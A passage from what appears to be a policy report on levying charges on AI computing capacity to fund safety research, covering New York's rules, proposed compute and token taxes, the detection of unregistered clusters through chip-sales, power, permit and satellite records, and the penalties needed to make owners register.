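Other policies in New York are likely to matter more to newcomers. In July 2026 Governor Hochul imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centres, Spangler reports. Companies with sites in the state can keep using them, but newcomers cannot build large ones there during that year. Hochul also wants to end the sales tax exemption for very large data centres, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. At the state's 4% rate, the tax on 151,000 H100s at $30,000 each would be about $180 million, six times the newcomer's yearly safety charge. Companies that bought their chips before the change would owe nothing on them, so the tax would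 work much like a charge on new capacity alone.

The governor has also asked the state's utility regulator to consider an insurance pool that data centre developers might have to pay into, to protect the grid against speculative projects. Such a pool could reasonably charge newcomers more than established companies because an untested developer is more likely to abandon a half-built site, but that reason doesn't apply to a safety fund.

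### Exemptions, phase-ins and thresholds

Any exemption shifts cost to the other payers. If the authority excused the newcomer in the table, the capacity rate would rise from $200 to $213, and the AI developer's bill would rise by about $3 million. That seems a modest price for letting a young company establish itself. If the authority also excused the largest group, perhaps because it does military work, the rate would rise to $435.

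New York exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, the state's publicly supported research computing project. A university in Massachusetts is not exempt, so it might have to register and pay if it had more than $500 million in revenue and trained a frontier model that people used in New York. Few universities could afford the training run today, but exempting academic research wherever it takes place would be simpler. Government laboratories appear to be outside the Act, since its definition of a person refers to nongovernmental organisations.

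Under New York's revenue test, a developer in a group with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, while one in a group with $501 million owes a full share and takes on the other duties of a large developer. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a company expecting $505 million could try to move $6 million of sales from December to January. Splitting itself up would not help, because the Act adds the revenue of all affiliates. Delaying sales would gain a fast-growing company only a year, but it might value a year without having to publish and follow a safety framework.

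#### Staying just below the line

Economists call this behaviour bunching. In a well-known example from France, many labour rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and far more companies have 49 employees than 50.

A capacity threshold could have the same effect. Suppose the charge applied only to owners with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, but then covered all of them at $200 each. An owner with 99,999 would pay nothing, and one more chip would bring a bill of $20 million. If each chip earned $1,000 a year after other costs, the owner would need another 25,000 chips to make up for the charge:

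profit from 25,000 more chips = 25,000 × $1,000 = $25 million

charge on 125,000 chips = 125,000 × $200 = $25 million

Any company that had planned a cluster of between 100,000 and 125,000 would therefore do better to stop just below the line.

The authority could remove this incentive with an allowance that exempts each owner's first 100,000 H100-equivalents from the charge. The five companies would then have a total of 2 million chargeable units, so the rate would be $250 per unit. The newcomer would pay $12.8 million instead of $30.2 million, the cloud provider would pay nothing, and the largest group would pay $275 million. An extra chip would still earn $750 after the charge, so no owner would have a reason to stop at 100,000. The authority would have to give one allowance to each ultimate parent, because an owner could otherwise put every site in a separate subsidiary and claim several.

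An allowance works only for charges. Registration still requires a threshold, and an owner that dislikes disclosure may stay below it even if registration is free.

#### Giving newcomers time

The authority could phase in the charge over a newcomer's first three years. If it charged a third of the full rate in the first year and two-thirds in the second, the company in the example would pay $10.1 million, $20.1 million and then $30.2 million. This would cost the other payers about $30 million in total. Here too, the discount should depend on the age of the whole group, because an established company could otherwise get the discount again by creating a new subsidiary for each cluster.

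Deferral would keep the principle that everyone pays. The newcomer would owe the full amount from the start but would not have to pay it until its yearly revenue passed, say, $500 million. At 8% interest, a first-year bill of $30.2 million paid three years late would come to $38 million. If the company failed before paying, the fund would lose the money, but the research would still exist, and the loss would probably be smaller than the cost of exempting every company with little revenue. An allowance plus deferral should protect most newcomers without letting well-funded ones use the research for free.

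Irwin and colleagues suggest similar protections for a much larger tax, including exemptions for small firms and a gradual phase-in that starts once AI profits become very large. Waiting for large profits makes sense for a tax meant to share the wealth AI creates, but it would work poorly for funding safety research, which is most useful before AI has transformed the economy.

### The dispute over compute and token taxes

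Most AI taxes proposed in 2026 were meant to pay for the effects of job losses. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill in late summer to tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes two ways of calculating the tax. One uses the value of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The other uses revenue from AI services and from certain dealings with affiliates. The company pays whichever is higher:

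tax = the larger of 2% × value of tokens and 3% × AI revenue

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise as it goes higher. The token calculation matters only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. This might happen if a company gave away a lot of free use, depending on how the law valued those tokens.

The AI developer in the earlier example, with $40 billion in revenue, would owe at least $1.2 billion, which is 24 times its capacity-based safety charge. The five companies together, with $95 billion in AI revenue, would owe nearly $2.9 billion.

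Other politicians favour different tax bases. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, and Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of data centres. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, and acknowledged that it would be against his financial interest.

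#### The case for taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their token tax at the point of sale. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate were 10%, the AI company would pay the government $0.10. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a company that bought an AI service to run its own business would pay nothing. Countries without their own AI developers could still collect the tax on their residents' use.

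Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the amounts in up to three stages. The provider would first estimate the token count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the two easier methods remain unsolved problems, so the tax would currently need the audits, which are the most intrusive method. Token counts also vary between languages and between models, and some models produce hidden tokens while they reason. A company that runs a free model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check it.

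These difficulties may be less serious for paid services, since a tax office could check a percentage tax against ordinary invoices. They are harder to avoid for free services and for companies that run their own models.

Irwin and colleagues rate both token taxes and FLOP taxes as highly auditable, though they concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. They see a low risk to innovation from token taxes and a high risk from FLOP taxes, but they are open to combining the two.

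#### The case against

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the economics newsletter Economic Forces, distinguishes taxes on hardware from taxes on what the hardware produces. It argues that a hardware tax breaks two common rules of tax theory. The first is that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, because the cost spreads to every later product. The second is that they should avoid taxing capital, because investors will build less of it and workers may end up bearing the cost through lower wages. It adds that computing may benefit people who don't pay for it, in which case a subsidy could make more sense than a tax.

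The newsletter is less critical of taxes on output, but points out that a token tax with an exemption for businesses is close to an ordinary sales tax. This is a fair criticism of the name, but less clearly one of the policy, since the newsletter itself favors broad consumption taxes.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, questions whether governments need the money. ITIF calculates that labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. ITIF also doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, and expects a tax to slow adoption, particularly by small firms. Past trends are limited evidence about AI, because its supporters expect it to break them, but the calculation shows how large the change would have to be.

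#### Which objections apply to a small safety charge

The arguments about unemployment and the tax base don't apply to a safety charge, which is not meant to replace income tax or support people who lose their jobs. Economic Forces, citing the economist Anton Korinek, also argues that a compute tax would raise too little. It would raise too little to pay everyone an income, but a charge of about 1% on 2.5 million chips is enough for the $500 million research budget.

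The warning about taxing a business input does apply, but the harm depends heavily on the rate. As Economic Forces notes, the loss grows with the square of the rate. A common approximation is:

lost value = ½ × responsiveness × rate² × yearly spending on computing

These estimates assume that use falls by 1% when the price rises by 1%. At $2 an hour each, yearly spending on 2.5 million H100s would be $43.8 billion. A 1.1% charge would raise $500 million and destroy about $3 million of value. A 10% tax would raise nearly nine times as much money but destroy $219 million of value, 77 times the loss from the smaller charge. If owners could easily move their chips to another country, use would fall more for the same price rise, and the loss would be larger.

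Any levy on computing capacity, even one dollar a chip, has to define what counts as taxable computing. Economic Forces asks, for example, whether a chip that renders a video game should count. A cluster register would already have had to settle this, so adding a charge would create little extra work. Companies would also gain less from relabelling their machines if the charge were $200 a year rather than $2,000.

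Exemptions would attract lobbying whatever the rate of the charge. The newsletter predicts requests for exemptions on behalf of medicine, climate research and national security, and a safety fund would get the same requests. An allowance based only on size is easier to defend against them than a list of worthy uses.

A small charge could also grow. Once the state has a list of owners and a way to bill them, a legislature short of money could raise the rate from $200 to $2,000 far more easily than it could create a new tax. It might do so for the purposes that critics of the Casar bill oppose. Writing a maximum yearly budget into the law would make such an increase more visible, but a later legislature could still change that maximum.

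## Finding clusters that have not registered

Some owners of large clusters will not register, either because they don't know that the rule covers them or because they would rather stay off the list. To find them, an authority has to compare its register with other records, such as chip makers' sales ledgers, utilities' connection requests and local building permits. A large cluster leaves traces in most of these records, but the authority has to distinguish them from traces of many other things.

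| Source | What it shows | Size at which it works | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | the first buyer and the first destination | any, down to one server | stock for resale, ordinary servers |
| Grid requests and meters | planned and actual power | tens of megawatts | Bitcoin mines, factories, ordinary data centres |
| Building and turbine permits | address, generators, often the owner | tens of megawatts | factories, projects that nobody builds |
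| Satellite images | construction, cooling and substations | 50 to 100 megawatts and above | warehouses, ordinary data centres |
| Thermal images | whether a site is running | large sites | anything else that gives off heat |
| Company accounts and loan filings | spending, sometimes serial numbers | tens of millions of dollars | chips bought to lease out |
| Job adverts | which chips a company uses, and roughly where | no clear minimum | universities, customers of cloud companies |
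| Insiders | almost anything, including what the chips are for | any | mistakes and grudges |

### Chip sales and customs records

Sales records are probably the best place for a domestic register to start. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, so an authority could ask about most of it by writing to those five companies. Nvidia's sales records don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the authority would need separate figures for those.

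Sales records often identify only the first buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of a Blackwell server rack in loan documents from a Shanghai data centre. Shipping such racks to China without a US licence is illegal. A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Within days Gigabyte had used serial numbers to trace its servers at the data centre to shipments it sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, as Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports. Gigabyte said it did not know how the servers had reached Shanghai.

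Customs records can show that goods moved on to another country, but they are hard to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, for instance because one records where goods were made and the other where they were loaded.

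A surge in imports is just as ambiguous. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the chips on. Malaysia was building at least some data centres. One of them, DayOne Nusajaya, is now among the five largest AI data centres by power that Epoch AI knows of.

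Individual shipments give stronger evidence, but outsiders can identify very few of them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

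A customs officer can see more than an outside researcher. The Straits Times describes an $11 million shipment, declared as "storage chassis", that arrived in Shanghai from Malaysia in May 2025. Its product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a storage chassis. If the authority had access to customs declarations, software could flag such contradictions automatically.

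### How many chips go missing

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how much computing capacity cannot be traced through sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

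Epoch made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or have gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, it reached a middle estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000. The two results roughly agree, but both ranges are so wide that the agreement provides only modest support for the estimate.

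The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. At a 25% detection rate, each chip in a proven case implies four smuggled chips in total, while at 10% it implies ten. An earlier study by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

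These figures are fairly encouraging for a domestic register. Owners at home have little reason to smuggle chips they can buy legally, and even abroad most chips seem to stay out of the black market. But a small share of the world's chips can fill many clusters. The middle estimate would be enough for more than 80 clusters of 7,900 H100s, the size needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

### The Megaspeed case

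Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment site by site, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch. Epoch estimates that the missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be newer models.

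The missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that the company itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site, although Megaspeed once presented a picture of that site to investors as its largest data centre.

Officials took a long time to act on Megaspeed. They began looking into the company in 2024 and asked for its records in May 2025, according to *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed on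 its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, a much lower standard than proof.

The test that raised the alarm only compared the chips a company had bought with the chips on its premises. A register would make the same comparison possible for every large owner each year, not only after a scandal. It could also cover smaller quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors charged a Chinese national in November over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as many AI servers do, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

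### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a House bill introduced in 2025, would require sellers to equip export-controlled chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell the Commerce Department if chips were found somewhere else. In November 2026, members of Congress proposed adding language from the bill to the yearly defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

Nvidia announced its own checks on 30 November. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the export-control bureau BIS. The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

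The delay is useful because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, where the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

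TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and it has shipped many more since. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed what will happen if a site fails. Nvidia has an interest in keeping large customers, so BIS should be able to see the raw results.

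Location checks would help a register most by showing when chips leave the site where their owner declared them, but not what the chips are doing. The new requirement also leaves out data centres owned by US companies, so an American register of domestic clusters could not rely on it.

### Power records and permits

Utilities often have more exact figures for a data centre's power supply than any outside observer could measure. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said that xAI's Colossus data centre was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from an existing substation and 142 from a new one, and that xAI had asked for another 150.

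However, developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project before choosing a site. An authority that counted every request would therefore count some clusters several times and include others that nobody will build. Meter readings are more reliable, but they come later and show average use rather than capacity. Epoch AI says AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so a site that averages 35 megawatts could have a capacity of 44 to 58 megawatts. The reading alone could not show whether the site exceeded a 50-megawatt threshold.

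It is also hard to tell from power records what the electricity is for. A Bitcoin mine and an AI cluster of the same size can have very similar bills. A utility could ask applicants what they plan to install, and a false answer would itself be evidence.

Permits are particularly useful for sites that generate their own electricity. Data centres usually need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and those with gas turbines need permits for the turbines too. The applications often contain the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of generators. Officials could once estimate a site's peak power by adding up the capacity of its generators, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre hub warns that the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup than they need at peak. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Some local governments don't publish permits,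 but a state or national authority could require them to forward applications for sites above a set size.

### Epoch AI's search for data centres

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for large AI data centres. Its researchers usually begin with a lead from a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or an earlier database, then look for the site in satellite images. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

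Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch concentrates on cooling because it gives a good indication of how much power a site uses, its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

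computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch then estimates the number of chips from the power draw and what it knows about which chips the owner has been buying.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Epoch's model gives the towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Other estimates are rougher. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts likely draws between 71 and 140. At the ratio Epoch found for Meta's Eagle Mountain site, that is 81,000 to 159,000 H100-equivalents, too wide a range to tell from an image whether the estimated site is above a threshold of 100,000.

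The type of chip adds more uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but has about a fifth less computing power. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

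Epoch's coverage has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, the project covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of all the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). It now covers 96 sites in several countries, with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

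This is impressive for a non-profit that cannot demand documents. But the 46% is not a detection rate. It would understate that rate because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest. It could also overstate it, because most of the sites Epoch found had appeared in the news or public records, and a cluster whose owner avoided registering might not have. Epoch acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. It also often cannot tell who uses a site.

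### Checking announcements against images

Companies' statements are a poor substitute for satellite images. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst who had also worked on Epoch's project examined two sites in detail.

The first was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna, an Emirati company, was building in Ajman. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had started, and an image taken the day before showed that it had. In April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork at the eastern end still looked incomplete, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the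 date for the first phase.

The second site was Colossus in Memphis. Permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph in April 2025 showed 35. Local people complained and xAI began removing some. An image from October showed 12, within the 15 that its new permit allowed. The April photograph was taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose. The Federation argues that a satellite could have shown the same thing, but in either case the investigators already knew where to look.

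The Federation finds satellite images much better for following construction than for discovering unknown sites, because large data centres vary too much in appearance, some resemble warehouses, and a nearby substation may serve someone else. The Federation recommends the method mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A government could not use satellites to police a register with a threshold of 7,900 H100-equivalents, or about 7 megawatts of computing equipment. Cost matters less for a government. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so monthly images of 100 known sites might cost $1.2 million a year at $1,000 each.

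Thermal images might show when a finished building starts operating. SatVu, a British satellite company, can distinguish areas about 3.5 metres across, and says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that changes in heat reveal when a site goes live, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. These are a vendor's claims, without published error rates. The method's main weakness for a regulator is that an image can show that equipment is running, but not that it is running AI. SatVu's own example is a Bitcoin mine in Texas.

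### Accounts, job adverts and insiders

Loan documents can be detailed, because a lender wants to know exactly what it can seize. The Shanghai filings listed the server models that borrowers had pledged, and one included a serial number. But they covered only the pledged equipment, a small part of a site that local media said could hold 800,000 servers.

Ordinary accounts show how much a company spends, but estimating its number of chips from that figure is difficult. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents showing 2.2 million AI chips in use, half as many as experts had forecast. An authority that relied on outside forecasts could have wrongly accused Microsoft of failing to declare 2 million chips.

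Job adverts are much weaker evidence, though they can help narrow a search. One of the companies at the Shanghai site had advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an address about half a kilometre away. But a university or a company that rents its chips might place the same advert.

The Microsoft documents also show the value of insiders, who may be the only people able to say what a cluster is used for. Insiders can also report sites too small to find from orbit. But most know only some of the facts. An electrician knows about the power supply, and an engineer may know about the training run but not who owns the building. An authority should therefore treat a tip as a reason to check other records. It may receive more tips if it offers protection or rewards.

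### How many owners comply

An EU database of data centres' energy use gives some idea of how incomplete a register might be. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have been required to report to it. The European Commission's first assessment counted about 770 reports, a little over a third of the number it expected.

That rate probably doesn't carry over to large AI clusters. The EU threshold corresponds to fewer than 600 H100s, so it covers thousands of sites, including server rooms at banks and universities. Many of their operators may not have known about the rule in its first year. A register of clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover perhaps a few dozen sites in any one country, and officials could phone each owner. The European experience is a better guide to a register with a very low threshold, such as the 16 H100s that Scher and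 colleagues propose.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows that a sudden fall in recorded activity may be misleading. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated China's share of the world's mining from the internet addresses of miners in a few large pools. Their estimate was more than two-fifths that spring, fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The researchers thought that many miners had probably never stopped, and that the addresses had given a false picture of where they were. In late 2025 Reuters cited an industry estimate that still put China's share at about 14%.

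AI training should be harder to overlook than mining. Mining machines work independently, so a small site with an ordinary internet connection is enough, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. Chinese miners also had to hide or shut down, whereas an AI company can register and carry on as before. Mining is a closer comparison for inference, which small sites can handle, and for any future rule that banned large training runs instead of only requiring registration. In both cases, officials should ask whether the activity has stopped or their source no longer detects it.

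### How long a search takes

Suppose an authority has a 5% chance of finding an unregistered cluster in any given month. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance of finding it within a given time is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of months

This gives a 46% chance of detection after one year and 71% after two. The authority would usually find the cluster eventually, but often too late. On 150,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 19 days, and the chance of detection in that time is about 3%.

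Starting the search during construction would help. Epoch found that large sites took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. If the authority began looking 18 months in advance, it would have a 60% chance of finding a site by the time the machines started running.

The formula assumes that every cluster is equally likely to be detected and that each month's chance is independent of earlier months, but neither assumption is quite true. Suppose half of the clusters have a 10% chance of detection each month, and the other half have none because they don't appear in any source that the authority uses. The average chance is still 5% at the start, but the authority would find only 36% of the clusters in a year and 46% in two. It could never find more than half from those sources. Adding a different kind of source would then help more than repeating the same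 search.

### Why one source is not enough

False alarms are the other problem. Suppose the authority screens 10,000 industrial sites, of which 20 contain unregistered clusters. Its method correctly flags 90% of the clusters but also wrongly flags 2% of the other sites:

clusters found = 20 × 90% = 18

false alarms = 9,980 × 2% ≈ 200

The authority would flag about 218 sites, of which only one in twelve would contain a cluster, and it would miss two clusters. A method that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms because unregistered clusters are so rare.

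Suppose the authority checks the 218 sites against a second source with the same error rates. If the two sources make mistakes independently, about 16 clusters and four false alarms remain, so four out of five remaining flags are correct. But the second source misses two clusters that the first one found.

The improvement depends on choosing sources that fail for different reasons. Bitcoin mines look like AI clusters in both power records and thermal images, because both reflect energy use. If the second source also flagged half of the 200 false alarms, about 116 sites would remain, and only one in seven would contain a cluster. Chip sales records would be a better second check on power records, since Bitcoin miners do not buy H100s.

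The authority can still pursue a site when the second source finds nothing. It could write to the owners of all 218 sites and ask what equipment they have, which would cost little and prompt some honest owners to register. It could then save its inspectors for sites that several sources had flagged and sites whose owners gave answers that did not match the records.

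## Penalties, inspections and rewards for reporting

An owner that receives the authority's letter has to decide whether to answer it honestly. If the company cares only about money, it will register when the expected penalty for hiding exceeds what it saves by hiding:

chance of detection × penalty > charge avoided + paperwork avoided + value of secrecy or speed

The newcomer with 151,000 H100-equivalents would save $30.2 million a year by avoiding the charge. The paperwork would cost far less, about $50,000 for the 333 hours that BIS expected each company to spend, at $150 an hour.

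### What the penalties would deter

New York's fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, about 1% of that charge. The state can also recover unpaid assessments, as DWT notes, but this only takes back what the company should have paid anyway. If the authority collects both the fine and the unpaid charge, and nothing else is at stake, hiding stops being profitable when the chance of detection exceeds:

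charge ÷ (charge + fine)

With New York's fine and a $30.2 million charge, that is 99%.

The FRONTIER Act has two penalties that could apply to breaking its registration rules. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a general clause allows up to $1 million a day for violating the section that contains those rules. A separate clause sets $10,000 a day for operating without a current statement, filing false information or failing to pay the fee. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office includes only the larger figure. Courts usually apply the more specific clause, so a company that broke only the registration rules would probably face $10,000 a day.

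Texas registers large cryptocurrency mines and can fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The table applies each fine to the same $30.2 million charge, though none of these regimes charges close to that much.

| Penalty | Fine for one year | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 99% |
| FRONTIER Act registration clause, $10,000 a day | $3.65m | 89% |
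| Texas mining register, up to $25,000 a day | $9.1m | 77% |
| FRONTIER Act general clause, up to $1m a day | $365m | 8% |

A developer that hid completely might still face the larger federal penalty, because it could not publish a safety framework or an audit summary without revealing itself, and each omission would break another rule in the same section. The $10,000 fine matters most for a well-known developer that follows the other rules but refuses to register or pay.

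Small fines can work when registration is nearly free. If a federal registry cost $1 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would save $200,000 a year by not registering, and a 5% chance of detection would offset that saving. If a legislature later added a research levy to the register, it would need to raise the fine.

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.2 billion. The newcomer, with $0.2 billion in revenue, would face at most €15 million, well below its capacity charge. California, which has no register, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

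Daily fines are also very small for short violations. If the authority found an unregistered cluster at the end of a 19-day training run, New York's fine would be $19,000. A better penalty would be a multiple of the unpaid charge, with a minimum for companies that owe little. At the invented detection rate of 5% a month, the authority has a 46% chance of finding a cluster within a year. To stop evasion from saving owners money on average, it would need to collect at least 2.2 times the charge from those it caught, or about $66 million from the newcomer.

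### What the calculation leaves out

At $2 an hour per chip, 150,000 idle H100s cost $7.2 million a day, so an owner that expected officials to delay its project by five days would gain more from avoiding the delay than from avoiding the charge. Registration alone should not delay a project, which is a good reason to keep it separate from approval.

Concern for their reputation discourages most large companies from hiding a site. A listed company that hid a $5 billion site would risk lawsuits from its investors and the loss of government contracts. A little-known company that leases its chips to one foreign customer has less to lose.

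Executives may also care more about prison than about a fine that shareholders pay. Under the Defense Production Act, which the 2023 reporting order relied on, willfully refusing to answer a compulsory survey can bring up to a year in prison. The FRONTIER Act has no prison term for failing to register, but it has one of up to ten years for willfully breaking an emergency order.

Fines work badly against companies that can't pay. If a start-up has pledged its chips to a bank and has $10 million left, a $66 million fine costs it no more than a $10 million one. The authority could rank its claim ahead of the lenders', which would give banks a reason to check that a cluster is registered before lending. Fines may also fail to deter a state-backed company, because its government may pay them or may have ordered the company to stay hidden. Conditions on the supply of power and chips are more promising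 against both kinds of company.

### Texas's register of cryptocurrency miners

Texas has a rare working example of a register of large computing sites. A 2023 state law requires cryptocurrency mining facilities to register if they have a total load above 75 megawatts and can cut their consumption when power is scarce. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, set out the details in its *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, signed in November 2024.

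A new facility must register within one working day of its power supply starting. It must name its owners, location and landlord, and forecast its peak load for each of the next five years. The operator must report any change within 30 days and renew the registration every year. MARA, a Bitcoin mining company, asked the commission to require updates only after "material" changes, the test New York uses for developers. The commission refused because companies would argue about what was material.

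MARA and the power company Vistra also asked for a lower class of penalty, capped at $1,000 a day. The commission replied that this might not be enough to make such large companies comply. New York's fine for large AI developers is the same amount, and most of those developers are far bigger than a cryptocurrency miner like MARA.

The Texas fine looks large enough to deter miners from skipping registration. The register carries no levy, so a miner that doesn't register avoids little more than some paperwork and some loss of privacy. If avoiding those were worth $50,000 a year, a detection chance of about half a per cent would offset the gain. The utility that supplies the mine also has its address and can read its meter. However, a miner that doesn't register can keep operating, as the commission pointed out when MARA objected to registering existing sites.

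Compliance is harder to judge. An industry group's president told the Texas Observer that 15 Texas operations each used more than 75 megawatts in 2025. This is only a rough guide to how many should have registered, because some may not meet the test for interruptible load and one operator may have several sites. Outsiders need names to check who is missing. In June 2025 the commission sued the state's attorney general to stop him from releasing some of the mining data to reporters, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). It argued that publication could lead to terrorism.

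The commission's own checks can be slow. Registrations expire on 1 March, but staff have until 31 December to list those that operators have not renewed. They then have another month to send the list to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. A mine could therefore be unregistered for 11 months before ERCOT found out.

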